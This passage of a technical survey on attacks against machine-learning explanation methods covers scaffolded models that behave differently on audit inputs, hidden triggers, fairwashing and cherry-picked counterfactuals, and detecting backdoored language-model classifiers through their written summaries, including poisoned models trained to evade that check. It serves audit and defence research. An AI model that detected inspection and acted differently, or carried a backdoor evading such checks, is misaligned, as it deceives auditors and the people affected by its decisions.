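H is the table of second derivatives, and λ sets how heavily training penalises it. If training reduced the curvature in the two-input example from 100 to 10, the same edit would change the gradient by 0.2 instead of 2. Second derivatives take a lot of computation for a large network, so most versions approximate them or penalise something related, such as the size of the weights.

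A more direct approach for LIME is to train the model to be nearly linear around each input. ExpO does this by fitting a linear formula to the model's outputs near each training example and penalising the squared error of the fit. If this works, LIME's own linear approximation should be more accurate, which should reduce both the noise between runs and the bias that remains after averaging.

Retraining also has a risk that smoothing doesn't. Some developers train models to match explanations drawn by hand by experts, such as heatmaps that cover the animal and not the background. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this closely resembles how attackers train models to produce forged explanations. Instead of learning to ignore the background, the model may keep relying on it and learn only to produce heatmaps that leave it out.

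### Guarantees and what they cover

A certified guarantee is a proof that one of the robustness definitions holds for a particular input, with particular numbers. The simplest kind relies on the fact that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, and the gradient is constant within each piece. A defender can compute the largest ball around the input that fits inside its piece, and no edit within that ball can change the gradient. This guarantee is exact, but it applies only to plain gradients, and the ball is small if the piece is small.

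Randomised smoothing covers more methods. It started as a defence for predictions. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. If one label wins by a wide margin, no small edit can overturn the vote. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies this to heatmaps by treating each pixel as something to classify, in effect as important or unimportant. For a choice between two labels, the standard result guarantees the winner within a radius of

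R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the size of the noise, p is the winner's share of the votes and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and a pixel that counts as important in 99% of the noisy copies, R is about 0.58.

How much protection this guarantee gives depends on how the attacker spreads the change across the image. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker who changes every value equally can move each by only 0.0015 before the guarantee stops applying. That is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Attacks that people can't see are often larger than this. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed heatmap, not the one the original method would have drawn.

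In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier certificates require smoothing classifiers so heavily that they lose accuracy, and that the guarantees are often too cautious to be useful. Their alternative, soft stability, works with any attribution method and uses sampling to estimate how likely the result is to survive a change. By a standard bound, about 740 random samples are enough to estimate this probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

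When the concern is inherent instability or ordinary variation in the data, a rate of this kind is probably more informative than a worst-case bound. It is weaker against an attacker, because if 99% of random changes are harmless, the attacker will look for the other 1%.

### EnsembleSHAP

Most certified explanations protect against prediction-preserving attacks. *EnsembleSHAP* guarantees that, in an explanation-preserving attack, at least some of the altered features will appear among the top-ranked ones.

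The method works only for a particular kind of classifier, which predicts by voting. For a text of d words, the system repeatedly picks k words at random, masks the rest and asks an ordinary classifier for a label. The label with the most votes wins. A word's importance is

α = (1/d) · P(a vote goes to the winning label, given that it includes the word)

The scores of all the words add up to the winner's share of the votes. Since the system has already collected the votes, the explanation adds only about 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text.

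To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose a review has 20 words and each vote is based on four of them. 65% of the votes are positive and 35% are negative. An attacker replaces one word to make the result negative.

- To overturn the result, at least 15% of all votes must switch from positive to negative. The attacker can only influence votes that include the altered word, so all of the switched votes include it.
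- Each vote's credit is split equally among its four words. The altered word's score for "negative" therefore rises by at least 0.15 / 4 = 0.0375. If it started at 0.012, it is now at least 0.0495.
- Another word can gain only from votes that it shares with the altered word. These make up about 3.2% of all votes, so its score rises by at most 0.0079.
- If the fifth-highest score for "negative" was 0.025 before the attack, at most four other words can now exceed 0.0329. The altered word must be in the top five.

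The votes that make the attack succeed also expose the attacker. This argument is weaker when the attacker alters more words, because the increase can be spread among them, and when the original vote was close, because fewer votes have to switch.

On images, the method treats square patches as features and reports the top 5%. The table gives the average share of altered patches that the proof guarantees will be in that top 5%.

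| Dataset | One altered patch | Three | Five | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| ImageNette | 96% | 89% | 84% | 94% |
| ImageNet-100 | 86% | 74% | 63% | 70% |

These guarantees are strong, but the last column shows their drawbacks. Each vote used only 5% of the image, and 72% accuracy is poor for CIFAR-10, where ordinary classifiers get well over 90%. Each certified prediction also took 10,000 votes, about as many queries as two default runs of LIME.

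The theorem also assumes that the attacker alters at most a fixed number of features and succeeds in changing the label, so it doesn't cover an attacker who only wants to change the explanation. Computing the bounds requires the clean input. A defender who has a clean review can establish in advance that any successful attack on it would be detectable, but one who receives a suspicious review has no clean version to work from. The proof also relies on sampling, and held with 99% confidence in the experiments.

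*EnsembleSHAP* reports that, in tests with real attacks, the five words its method ranked highest included 89% of the trigger words an attacker had planted in film reviews, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because, to save queries, the researchers computed the Shapley values on the ordinary classifier instead of the voting system, which is a slightly different model.

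### Self-explaining security models

Another way to avoid the weaknesses of LIME and SHAP is to build a model that produces its own explanation. Shreekumar and colleagues designed one, called XSEC, for security data. During training, it learns ten typical patterns for each class, each with a mask that selects a few features. To classify a new file or connection, it compares the selected features with each pattern and adds up the evidence. The explanation consists of the masks of the best-matching patterns, weighted by how well each pattern matched.

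Shreekumar and colleagues report that XSEC scored 100% for stability on all five datasets, while LIME scored between 12% and 56%. Their test runs each method twice on the same model and input with different random seeds, so XSEC always scores 100% because it uses no randomness after training. Plain gradients also scored 100%, even though attackers have been forging them since 2017.

The test doesn't cover anything that an attacker or a developer might change. Shreekumar and colleagues separately ran an attack on phishing data that kept the label and tried to change the explanation. XSEC's explanations before and after the attack had a cosine similarity of 0.754, compared with 0.131 for LIME. LIME's usual noise may explain part of its low score, since two runs on unchanged phishing data shared only 56% of their top ten features. The attack was also adapted from one designed for gradient methods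 and did not target XSEC's masks. Shreekumar and colleagues say the result doesn't establish robustness against attackers who adapt. They also didn't retrain the model to see whether it would learn the same masks, although retraining can change explanations more than rerunning a tool does.

XSEC's explanations may be stable partly because they are coarse. Every input in a class draws on the same ten masks, and every feature in a mask gets the same credit, however much the model relied on it. The loss of accuracy was small on most datasets but noticeable on phishing, where XSEC wrongly flagged 7.1% of legitimate sites, against 3.1% for the best alternative. For a team that already struggles with false alarms, the extra ones could outweigh the better explanations.

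### When stability helps the attacker

Suppose a face-recognition gate comes with a guarantee that any two photos within a distance δ of each other get nearly the same heatmap. An attacker alters a photo by less than δ, and the gate admits the wrong person. Because of the guarantee, the heatmap still highlights the face in the usual way without any extra effort from the attacker, so a guard who reviews it sees nothing odd.

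The same-prediction restriction doesn't solve this, because it allows the heatmap to change when the label changes but doesn't require it to. A defender could require the explanation to change visibly whenever the label does, but Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this would help an attacker who wants to change both as much as possible.

Attackers can also preserve an explanation without any help from the defender. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) presents an attack on classifiers of signals such as heart recordings. The attack forces a chosen wrong label while keeping the explanation consistent enough to pass an audit that checks only explanations. On heart recordings, it changed the label about as often as the strongest attacks that ignored the explanation.

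A stability check can cover part of this gap with no extra work. Its second step discards edits that change the prediction, but those edits can help reveal an attack, because inputs that an attacker has pushed just across a decision boundary are often fragile. Some defences for language models already use this fragility by altering a prompt at random and checking whether the response changes. If most harmless edits to a photo flip the gate's decision back to "no match", the guard should distrust the match, even if the heatmap looks normal.

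None of these defences shows that an explanation is correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) criticises earlier robust explanation methods on these grounds, because they can produce a very stable heatmap that highlights the wrong region. LIME's small negative score for "plot" in the film-review example is also stable once LIME has enough copies. The explanation of a scaffolded model is stable too, and the model can detect the artificial inputs used in a stability check. Faithfulness can be tested as well, by deleting the top-ranked features and checking that the prediction changes, but deletion also creates an artificial input, which a scaffolded model may detect.

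## Models altered so that their explanations mislead

A scaffolded model follows one rule on real inputs and another on the artificial inputs that explanation methods send. LIME and Kernel SHAP test a model almost entirely with artificial inputs, so they accurately describe the second rule. The explanation misleads because readers assume the model applies the same rule to real people.

Averaging more runs doesn't help against this attack, because it doesn't depend on random instability. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

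### How scaffolding works

Suppose a lender wants to reject applicants because of their ethnicity, and a regulator plans to inspect the model with LIME. The lender builds a model from three parts:

- a biased rule, f, which decides by ethnicity
- a harmless rule, ψ, which decides by a decoy feature, such as whether the application number is even
- a detector, which guesses whether a record describes a real applicant

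The complete model e then works as follows:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector judges x to be real

e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

The detector can easily recognize the records LIME generates because LIME changes each column separately, which can turn a 45-year-old with 20 years in the same job into a 24-year-old with 22 years in it. The model applies the harmless rule to such records, so LIME's explanation is that the decision depends on the application number.

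In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues trained such a detector on a mixture of real records and altered copies. In a two-dimensional plot, the copies were spread out very differently from the real records. Kernel SHAP's artificial records are harder to recognise because they keep some of the applicant's own values. The lender needs to know roughly how the regulator's tool generates its records, but not when the inspection will happen.

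### Results for models that decided by race or gender

Slack and colleagues built scaffolded models for three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida, Communities and Crime covers 1,994 places in the United States, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rules were crude. The COMPAS rule, for example, labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.

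The table gives results for models with one decoy feature, tested on the 10% of records that the researchers had held out. "Misled" means that the explanation ranked the decoy first instead of the feature that determined the model's decision.

| Dataset | Feature that decided | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Same decisions as the biased rule (built against LIME) | Same decisions as the biased rule (built against SHAP) |
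|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42. The attack worked somewhat less well on SHAP, especially when the harmless rule combined two decoys. In that case, it kept the deciding feature from ranking first for only 67% of COMPAS records and 71% of the communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. When no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several features, including race.

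Fooling SHAP also weakened the discrimination that the attack was meant to hide. When the detector mistakes a real person for an artificial record, the lender applies the harmless rule and fails to discriminate. The decoy in the communities data was random, so the harmless rule should agree with the biased one about half the time by chance. The attack's 75% agreement with the biased rule therefore suggests that the detector misjudged about half of the real communities. But when Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) rebuilt the attack with slightly different settings in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, their version matched the biased rule on 97% to 99% of the communities.

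The attacker also has to guess which tool the auditor will use. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Changing the settings of a single tool protected the auditor much less than switching tools. The attack on LIME worked equally well over a wide range of bandwidths, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the auditor summarised the background data with 5 or 15 typical records instead of the expected 10.

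These experiments don't show that an auditor would have missed the bias. On COMPAS, the original rule labelled all African American defendants high-risk and nobody else, and the scaffolded models made nearly the same decisions, so counting the decisions by race would have revealed the bias. The attack matters more when the bias is mild, a case Slack and colleagues did not test. If a lender's model slightly penalised one ethnic group, real differences in income could account for part of the gap in approvals, and an auditor might turn to an explanation to find out how much.

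### Sending the model realistic inputs

Slack and colleagues found that the attack fails if the detector is poor. They measured the detector's quality by its F1 score, which is 1 if it makes no mistakes. LIME became very easy to fool once the score passed about 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but hiding race completely required a very accurate detector. An auditor can therefore defend against the attack by making the artificial records harder to recognise.

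Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, give the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain a prediction about a large house, SHAP may keep its size and fill in a low price from another record, and the mismatch reveals that the resulting record is artificial. They replaced this sampling with generators that learn from the training data how features vary together, so that a large house usually gets a high price. The best of their three generators used decision trees.

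They also tested attackers who knew about the defence and had trained their detectors on records from the auditor's own generator. The table shows how often the explanation correctly ranked the hidden feature first, for models with one decoy and the tree-based generator.

| Tool and dataset | Ordinary sampling, ordinary attack | Realistic sampling, ordinary attack | Realistic sampling, attacker trained on the same generator |
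|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LIME, German Credit | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| LIME, Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SHAP, COMPAS | 43% | 93% | 20% |
| SHAP, German Credit | 10% | 28% | 0% |
| SHAP, Communities and Crime | 18% | 24% | 0% |

With LIME, the defence worked almost perfectly on two datasets but failed completely on the third, the communities data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think it failed because many columns in that dataset depend tightly on one another. For instance, the shares of different ethnic groups must add up to 100%. The generated data violated such constraints, and a detector could learn to detect the violations. With SHAP, the defence lost most of its effectiveness once the attacker had prepared for it, probably because SHAP still inserts the generated values into the original record, which creates some odd combinations.

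Even a low rate, if it is above zero, can be useful to an auditor who explains many records. If race comes first in 20% of explanations, an auditor who checks 50 defendants will see it about ten times, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja argue that a few such cases are enough to alert the auditor.

Even when realistic sampling fails to expose discrimination, it can reduce the number of people affected. On COMPAS, the model built against ordinary LIME applied its biased rule to 98% of real defendants. The model built against LIME with the tree-based generator applied it to 54%, because its detector misclassified the rest as artificial records. For SHAP, the figure fell from 80% to 43%. If the attacker applied the biased rule only when the detector gave at least a 70% probability that a record was real, the rule reached 14% of defendants for LIME and 31% for SHAP.

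Attackers did worse when they trained on a different generator from the auditor's. SHAP with the tree-based generator found race in 63% of COMPAS cases when the generators differed, compared with 20% when they matched. Auditors should therefore keep their choice of generator secret and use more than one. Attackers could respond by training on several generators at once, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested only one at a time.

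To build a generator, the auditor needs the provider's training data or something very similar. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to guarantee this access for sensitive models. But a dishonest provider could hand over doctored data. Their experiments did not test this, because the auditor and the attacker used the same genuine records.

New sampling also changes the explanations of honest models. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found that SHAP's explanations changed little but LIME's changed considerably, so an auditor can't treat the old and new versions of LIME as interchangeable. They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values without fitting a surrogate. With its ordinary sampling, IME found the hidden feature in 77% of COMPAS cases, 67% of German Credit cases and 8% of the communities. They call IME the most robust of the three methods, though its result on the communities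 shows that it can also fail badly.

Other researchers have narrowed the sampling without building a full generator. A survey by Baniecki and Biecek describes a version of SHAP by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues that draws its replacement values from records close to the one it explains. It also describes a version of LIME by Shrotri and colleagues that lets the user exclude certain records, such as those of people who started work before they were born. Both reduced the effect of scaffolding, but the survey gives no success rates and reports no test against an attacker who had trained on the new samples. Carmichael and Scheirer add that the LIME version needs an expert to write the constraints by hand and works only on data with discrete values. They also say it is unclear how the SHAP version affects the quality of ordinary explanations.

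### Looking for odd behaviour on artificial inputs

An auditor can also keep the ordinary artificial records and check whether the model treats them strangely. Carmichael and Scheirer start with a set of real records that the auditor has collected and ask the model for its decision on each. To judge the decision on a new record, they find its 15 nearest neighbours among the real ones and calculate

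score = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same measures the distance to the neighbours that got the same decision and d_other the distance to those that got a different one. If the model rejects an applicant whose distance to rejected neighbours is 3 and to approved neighbours is 1, the score is 0.25, and the rejection looks out of place.

A scaffolded model decides artificial cases by the decoy, so its decisions often clash with those it gives to similar real people. The auditor scores a batch of real records and a batch of artificial ones and compares the two distributions. The measure that Carmichael and Scheirer use is roughly the average score on real records minus the average on artificial ones. They calculated it for three unaltered models and five scaffolded ones with each tool:

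| Tool | Unaltered models | Scaffolded models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

Any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separates the two groups for SHAP, but LIME needs one between 0.11 and 0.12. LIME's artificial records are so far from real ones that even an unaltered model's decisions on them look odd.

The result for LIME is less convincing than the perfect separation suggests. The highest unaltered score and the lowest scaffolded score each varied by about 0.01 over repeated trials, as much as the gap between them. Carmichael and Scheirer also found the range of workable thresholds from the same eight cases, whereas an auditor would have to choose a threshold in advance. All the models followed simple rules, and a complicated unaltered model might behave more erratically on impossible records and set off false alarms.

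An auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation by discarding artificial records on which the model's decision looks out of place, drawing new ones, and running LIME or SHAP on what remains. This brought the hidden feature back to the top in every test setting except LIME on the communities data with one decoy. There, the hidden feature, the share of white residents, appeared more often in second place but not in first.

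For this defence, the auditor needs only the model's final decisions and a set of realistic records, which don't have to come from the provider's training data. On COMPAS, the scoring worked almost as well with a tenth of the records, and the result stabilised after about 1,000 artificial queries. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend spacing out these queries to avoid making the provider suspicious. They did not test a provider that uses the scaffold only occasionally, which would be harder to catch.

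They also didn't test a provider that designs its model to pass the check. *Crushing the Evidence* (Kumar and Kasyap, 2026) found that this kind of anomaly detection flagged scaffolded models on all four datasets but missed models whose developers had trained the evasion into the weights.

### Comparing tools and checking real decisions

Since models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, an auditor can run both and investigate when they disagree. The auditor needs only ordinary query access to the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe a similar check that runs LIME with and without constraints on its sampling, where a large difference between the results can expose a discriminatory model.

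Disagreement between LIME and SHAP is only a reason to look further, because they often disagree about unaltered models too. They may also agree about an altered model, since models built to fool SHAP sometimes fooled LIME as well. Slack and colleagues did not measure how many scaffolded models a comparison would catch or how many unaltered ones it would flag. They also didn't build a model to fool both tools at once, which a provider that expected the comparison would try.

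An auditor can avoid the problem of artificial inputs by comparing outcomes for real applicants who have similar finances but different ethnicities. If a scaffolded model classified these applicants as artificial, it would apply the harmless rule to them and so would no longer discriminate against them. The comparison requires records that include ethnicity, which lenders may not collect, and enough similar pairs to rule out chance.

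If there are too few pairs, the auditor can take a real applicant's record and change only the ethnicity. The altered record is plausible, so a detector trained on LIME's noisy copies would probably accept it as real. A provider that expected this test could train its detector on such records, but it would struggle to do so without also misjudging real applicants, because one person's altered record may look exactly like another person's real one.

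### Altered weights and hidden triggers

A developer can also make explanations misleading without a separate detector. Suppose a lender's records list both an applicant's age and year of birth, and ignore birthdays for simplicity. In 2026, these two formulas give every real applicant the same score:

score = −0.01 × age

score = 0.01 × (year of birth − 2026)

A gradient explanation of the second formula gives age a score of 0. The score is correct for the formula, but a 60-year-old can't use it to find out whether the lender penalises age. Comparing the two models' decisions on any number of real applicants would show no difference. The auditor would have to change age and year of birth together, as happens in real life, to see that both formulas treat older people the same way.

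Large neural networks have thousands of inputs that overlap like this, which gives the developer many ways to change the explanations without changing the decisions. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Heo and colleagues retrained image classifiers so that their heatmaps became misleading while their accuracy stayed about the same. Anders and colleagues manipulated gradient-based explanations for images and credit data in a similar way.

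Manipulation is harder to find when it depends on a hidden trigger, because the model's explanations look normal until an input carries that secret mark. Baniecki and Biecek report that Noppel and colleagues built triggers for prediction-preserving, explanation-preserving and dual attacks, and tested them on small photographs and pictures of traffic signs.

A buyer who tests the model on ordinary images will not see any of this, because none of them carries the mark. A supplier who knows the mark can use it after the sale. Baniecki and Biecek compared published attacks with published defences and found no defence that clearly addressed hidden triggers in explanations. They mention methods that certify explanations against changes to a model's weights. Such a certificate covers a given set of weights, so it would help a customer who feared tampering with a sound model more than one whose model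 had already been altered to mislead when they bought it.

Hidden triggers also work on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different decision. Many tools find this advice by starting from the applicant's record and changing it step by step towards approval, so a small change to the starting record can lead to different advice. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained neural networks to exploit this on the communities data. An auditor would see advice that was about equally demanding for both groups, but a small secret change to the favoured group's records gave that group much easier advice.

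| Search method | Cost for the disfavoured group | Cost for the favoured group | Favoured group with the secret change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Sparse Wachter | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The cost measures how much a record would have to change to get the better outcome. With DiCE, the two groups already differed by about 7 points before the secret change, which a careful auditor might notice. The manipulated networks were within one percentage point of ordinary ones in accuracy, so an accuracy test would not have caught them. Looking for artificial records wouldn't help either, because the searches start from records that look real. An auditor could repeat each search from several slightly different starting points and check whether the advice becomes much easier to follow, although random changes might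 miss the one the provider trained the network to respond to.

### Catching poisoned language models by their written explanations

When an attacker plants a trigger designed only to change a model's predictions, the model's explanations may reveal the trigger. This is easiest to see in language models that classify text and write a short reason for each label. Moderation services use these models because operators can change the policy without retraining, and reviewers can read the reasons.

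Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, studied classifiers that an attacker had poisoned during fine-tuning. Any text that contained a hidden trigger, such as a rare string of letters or an innocent-looking sentence, got the label that the attacker had chosen. Their defence asks the model for a label and a one-sentence summary, then checks whether the summary draws on the text:

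drift = 1 − (the larger of two overlap scores)

One overlap score is the share of the summary's meaningful words that also appear in the text. The other measures how closely the summary's wording resembles any single clause of the text, giving more weight to rare words.

For the review "i had to look away – this was god awful", an honest summary might be "The reviewer had to look away because it was awful". Three of its four meaningful words ("look", "away" and "awful") appear in the review, so the drift is at most 0.25. If a trigger forces the label "positive", the model has to justify praise that the review doesn't contain. It might write "The acting is charming and the story moving", which shares no meaningful words with the review and so has a drift of 1.

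To set the threshold, the defender needs 256 ordinary texts without the trigger. The defender doesn't need to see inside the model or know anything about the trigger. The check uses one query per text and compares each summary with those of clean texts that got the same label, because some labels naturally lead to vaguer summaries.

Liu and Zou tried this on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with five datasets and four kinds of trigger. Without the check, at least 98.7% of texts containing a trigger got the attacker's label. With it, no more than 1.9% got through on the four datasets of film reviews, questions and online comments. The check wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. A rival approach, which asks the model to reason and then tests whether the reasoning fits the answer, usually let more than 90% of attacks through. A poisoned model can reason consistently towards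 a false label, so a defence has to compare its reasoning with the text.

News articles were harder to check. With Qwen, 1.2% to 9.8% of attacks succeeded for three kinds of trigger, but 50.3% succeeded for the fourth, a natural-sounding sentence about buying something with friends. With Mistral, only 1% of attacks using that sentence succeeded, so the failure seems to depend on how the model writes its summaries. In a single run with Qwen, averaging the drift over five sampled summaries reduced this attack's success rate to 23.7%, but the check then flagged 7% of clean articles. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may write summaries that are easier or harder to check.

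The defence mostly failed when the attacker also trained the explanations. Liu and Zou poisoned Qwen to give the chosen label and a summary that drew on the article. For three of the four triggers, attacked articles then tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. Even when the defender accepted false alarms on 10% of clean articles, 69% to 92% of attacks succeeded.

For this case, they added a more demanding check for articles that pass the simple one:

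1. The model quotes the passages that support its label.
2. It classifies those passages alone, and then the article without them.
3. It classifies the headline, the opening and other parts of the article separately.
4. The defender looks for two warning signs: the quoted passages or the separate parts get a different label, or the article keeps its label even without the passages that supposedly support it. An article that shows these signs more strongly than clean articles usually do is flagged for review.

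A trigger sentence can make a model classify a football report as science, but the model still labels most parts of the report as sport when it reads them separately. Checking for this mismatch reduced the share of successful attacks to between 46% and 63% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Doubling the false-alarm rate to 20% lowered the share only to between 43% and 51%. At the higher rate, a service with 10,000 clean articles a day would send 2,000 to human reviewers and still miss about half the attacks. The check also takes up to 12 queries per article.

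The quotations are weak evidence because the poisoned model both selects them and checks whether they support its label. It can even quote the trigger sentence, since that sentence is part of the article. Liu and Zou suggest that a separate model could do the checking, though this would cost more. The poisoned model would then no longer check its own quotations, but a real quotation that fits the label might still have had no effect on the decision.

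## Providers that choose which explanation to show

A lender can give misleading explanations by choosing how to explain its model, without altering the model, planting a trigger or building a scaffolded model. It can rerun a random method until the result looks good, or choose the explanation method, the background data, the surrogate model or the counterfactual. Each of these choices can look reasonable to an outsider.

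### What a provider can choose

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four explanation methods on the same person's record and the same model, which predicted income from 12 features. An exact version of SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the credit. A method based on DiCE, a tool that searches for counterfactuals, ranked the ninth feature highest. Both tools worked correctly, but SHAP compares the person with other people, while the DiCE method looks at which changes would flip the decision. A provider that dislikes the SHAP result can switch to DiCE and cite published research in its defence.

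The choice of background data can remove a feature from a SHAP explanation altogether. Suppose a lender's score is twice the applicant's income in tens of thousands of euros, minus 3 if the applicant lives in a certain district. An applicant who lives there earns €30,000. Half of all applicants live in the district, and the average income is €35,000 both inside and outside it. SHAP then gives these scores:

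| Background data | Income | District |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −1 | −1.5 |
| Applicants from the same district | −1 | 0 |

The district scores 0 in the second row because everyone in that background lives there, so the applicant's address no longer differs from the average. The lender could justify this background by saying that it is fair to compare people with their neighbours. Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data on two groups. When they switched the background from everyone to one group, almost all of the credit moved from one feature to the other.

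Counterfactuals give the provider even more options. On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 valid counterfactuals for each applicant. One might involve a smaller loan, another more savings, and another a different age. Each is true in the sense that the model would have approved the changed application, so the lender can leave out every counterfactual that involves a protected characteristic without saying anything false.

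### Fairwashing with a substitute model

A provider can also explain a complex model with a simple surrogate that it picked because the surrogate looks fair. *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization* (Aïvodji and colleagues, 2019) described this practice, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) summarises how it works. The provider trains an interpretable surrogate, such as a short list of if-then rules, and optimises it for both fidelity and fairness. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the surrogate agrees with the original model, and fairness might be measured by how small the gap is between two groups' approval rates. Many surrogates usually have about the same fidelity, so the provider can present the fairest.

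A little disagreement with the original model can hide a lot of unfairness. Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that rejects 50 of the approved men and approves 50 of the rejected women would approve 250 of each. It agrees with the model on 90% of cases and shows no gap at all. For two groups of equal size, the smallest gap that a surrogate can show is

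apparent gap = max( 0, true gap − 2 · (1 − fidelity) )

A surrogate with 95% fidelity could still halve the gap to 10 points. This is the best case for the provider, because the errors of a short list of rules may not fall exactly where they help the provider.

Hinns and colleagues describe two ways to look for fairwashing. An auditor can build many surrogates of similar fidelity and measure how much their fairness varies, to see how much choice the provider had. An auditor can also check whether the surrogate imitates the model worse for one group than for the other. In the example, fidelity is 90% for both men and women, so comparing the two figures would find no difference. The auditor would have to notice that all the errors about men are rejections and all the errors about women are approvals. No method detects fairwashing in every case, because any imperfect surrogate disagrees with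 the model somewhere.

If the auditor can see the original model's decisions, counting approvals by sex is simpler and needs no surrogate. But equal approval rates don't prove equal treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives the example of two applicants who differ only in their group and both get a loan. The model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. The paper argues that post-hoc explanation methods can never certify that a model treats groups alike in this sense.

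### The argument that explanations are underdetermined

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of black-box models can't protect people whose interests conflict with the provider's. They distinguish such cases from cooperative ones, such as a developer looking for errors in a model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A complex model has no single true reason for a decision. Every explanation method has to assume which property of the model is worth reporting.
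2. Tests can rule out methods that barely respond to the model, but can't show which of two reasonable methods is more correct.
3. The provider can therefore choose a plausible explanation that suits it, and an outsider can't show that the choice was wrong.
4. People need correct explanations to contest a decision or do better next time, so explanations chosen by the provider don't serve those purposes.

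A provider can also change the explanation by choosing a different model. On a diabetes dataset, linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for the two models. On the German Credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An examiner would struggle to argue that a lender should have used one accurate model instead of another.

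Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier on breast cancer data twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. The first version was 96% accurate, but its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from the second's. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything.

Even when a decision has no single true reason, it is possible to show that a provider's choice of explanation was wrong for some types of explanation. A counterfactual, for example, makes a definite claim that anyone who can query the model can check. The experiments show that explanations differ, but they don't measure how often a lender could find one that hides a particular feature. As with choosing among random runs, a dominant feature is probably hard to hide.

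The best reply to the argument is that fixed procedures and outside access would leave the provider much less to choose. Accounting has a similar problem, because a company can spread the cost of a machine over its lifetime in several reasonable ways. Accounting rules can limit manipulation by making the company choose one method and keep using it, even if no method is the single correct one. A regulator could likewise fix the explanation method, settings, background data and random seeds before a lender sees any applications. The resulting explanation would still be one of several reasonable ones, but the lender would not have selected it to suit the case.

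Bordt and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They point out that a provider would still control the model and its training data, both of which affect the explanations. They add that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, because the examiner can compare approval rates on data she chooses. It helps a rejected applicant less, because he can't query the model and wants to know what to change. A standard explanation would be useful to him, and the examiner could check a sample of these explanations to see whether the lender had followed the procedure.

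### Detecting cherry-picked counterfactuals

Hinns and colleagues tested how well such checks work. In their definition, a provider has models, methods for generating counterfactuals, and a rule for ranking the results. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the rule the provider really uses.

The difficulty is that an auditor knows only the rule that the provider states. In one of their examples, a lender rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary contract. Two of the available counterfactuals are:

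- **A:** she earns €28,000 and is a man
- **B:** she earns €26,000, has a permanent contract and is 31

If the lender prefers the fewest changes, A wins by two changes to three, and showing her B is cherry-picking. But after seeing both, the lender can claim that it ranks counterfactuals by distance. It rescales income and age so that the candidates' values run from 0 to 1, and counts a change of sex or contract as 1. The distances are then

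A: √(0.3² + 1²) ≈ 1.044

B: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.025

B now ranks first. Both ranking rules are standard, so an auditor who hears only about the second has no reason to object.

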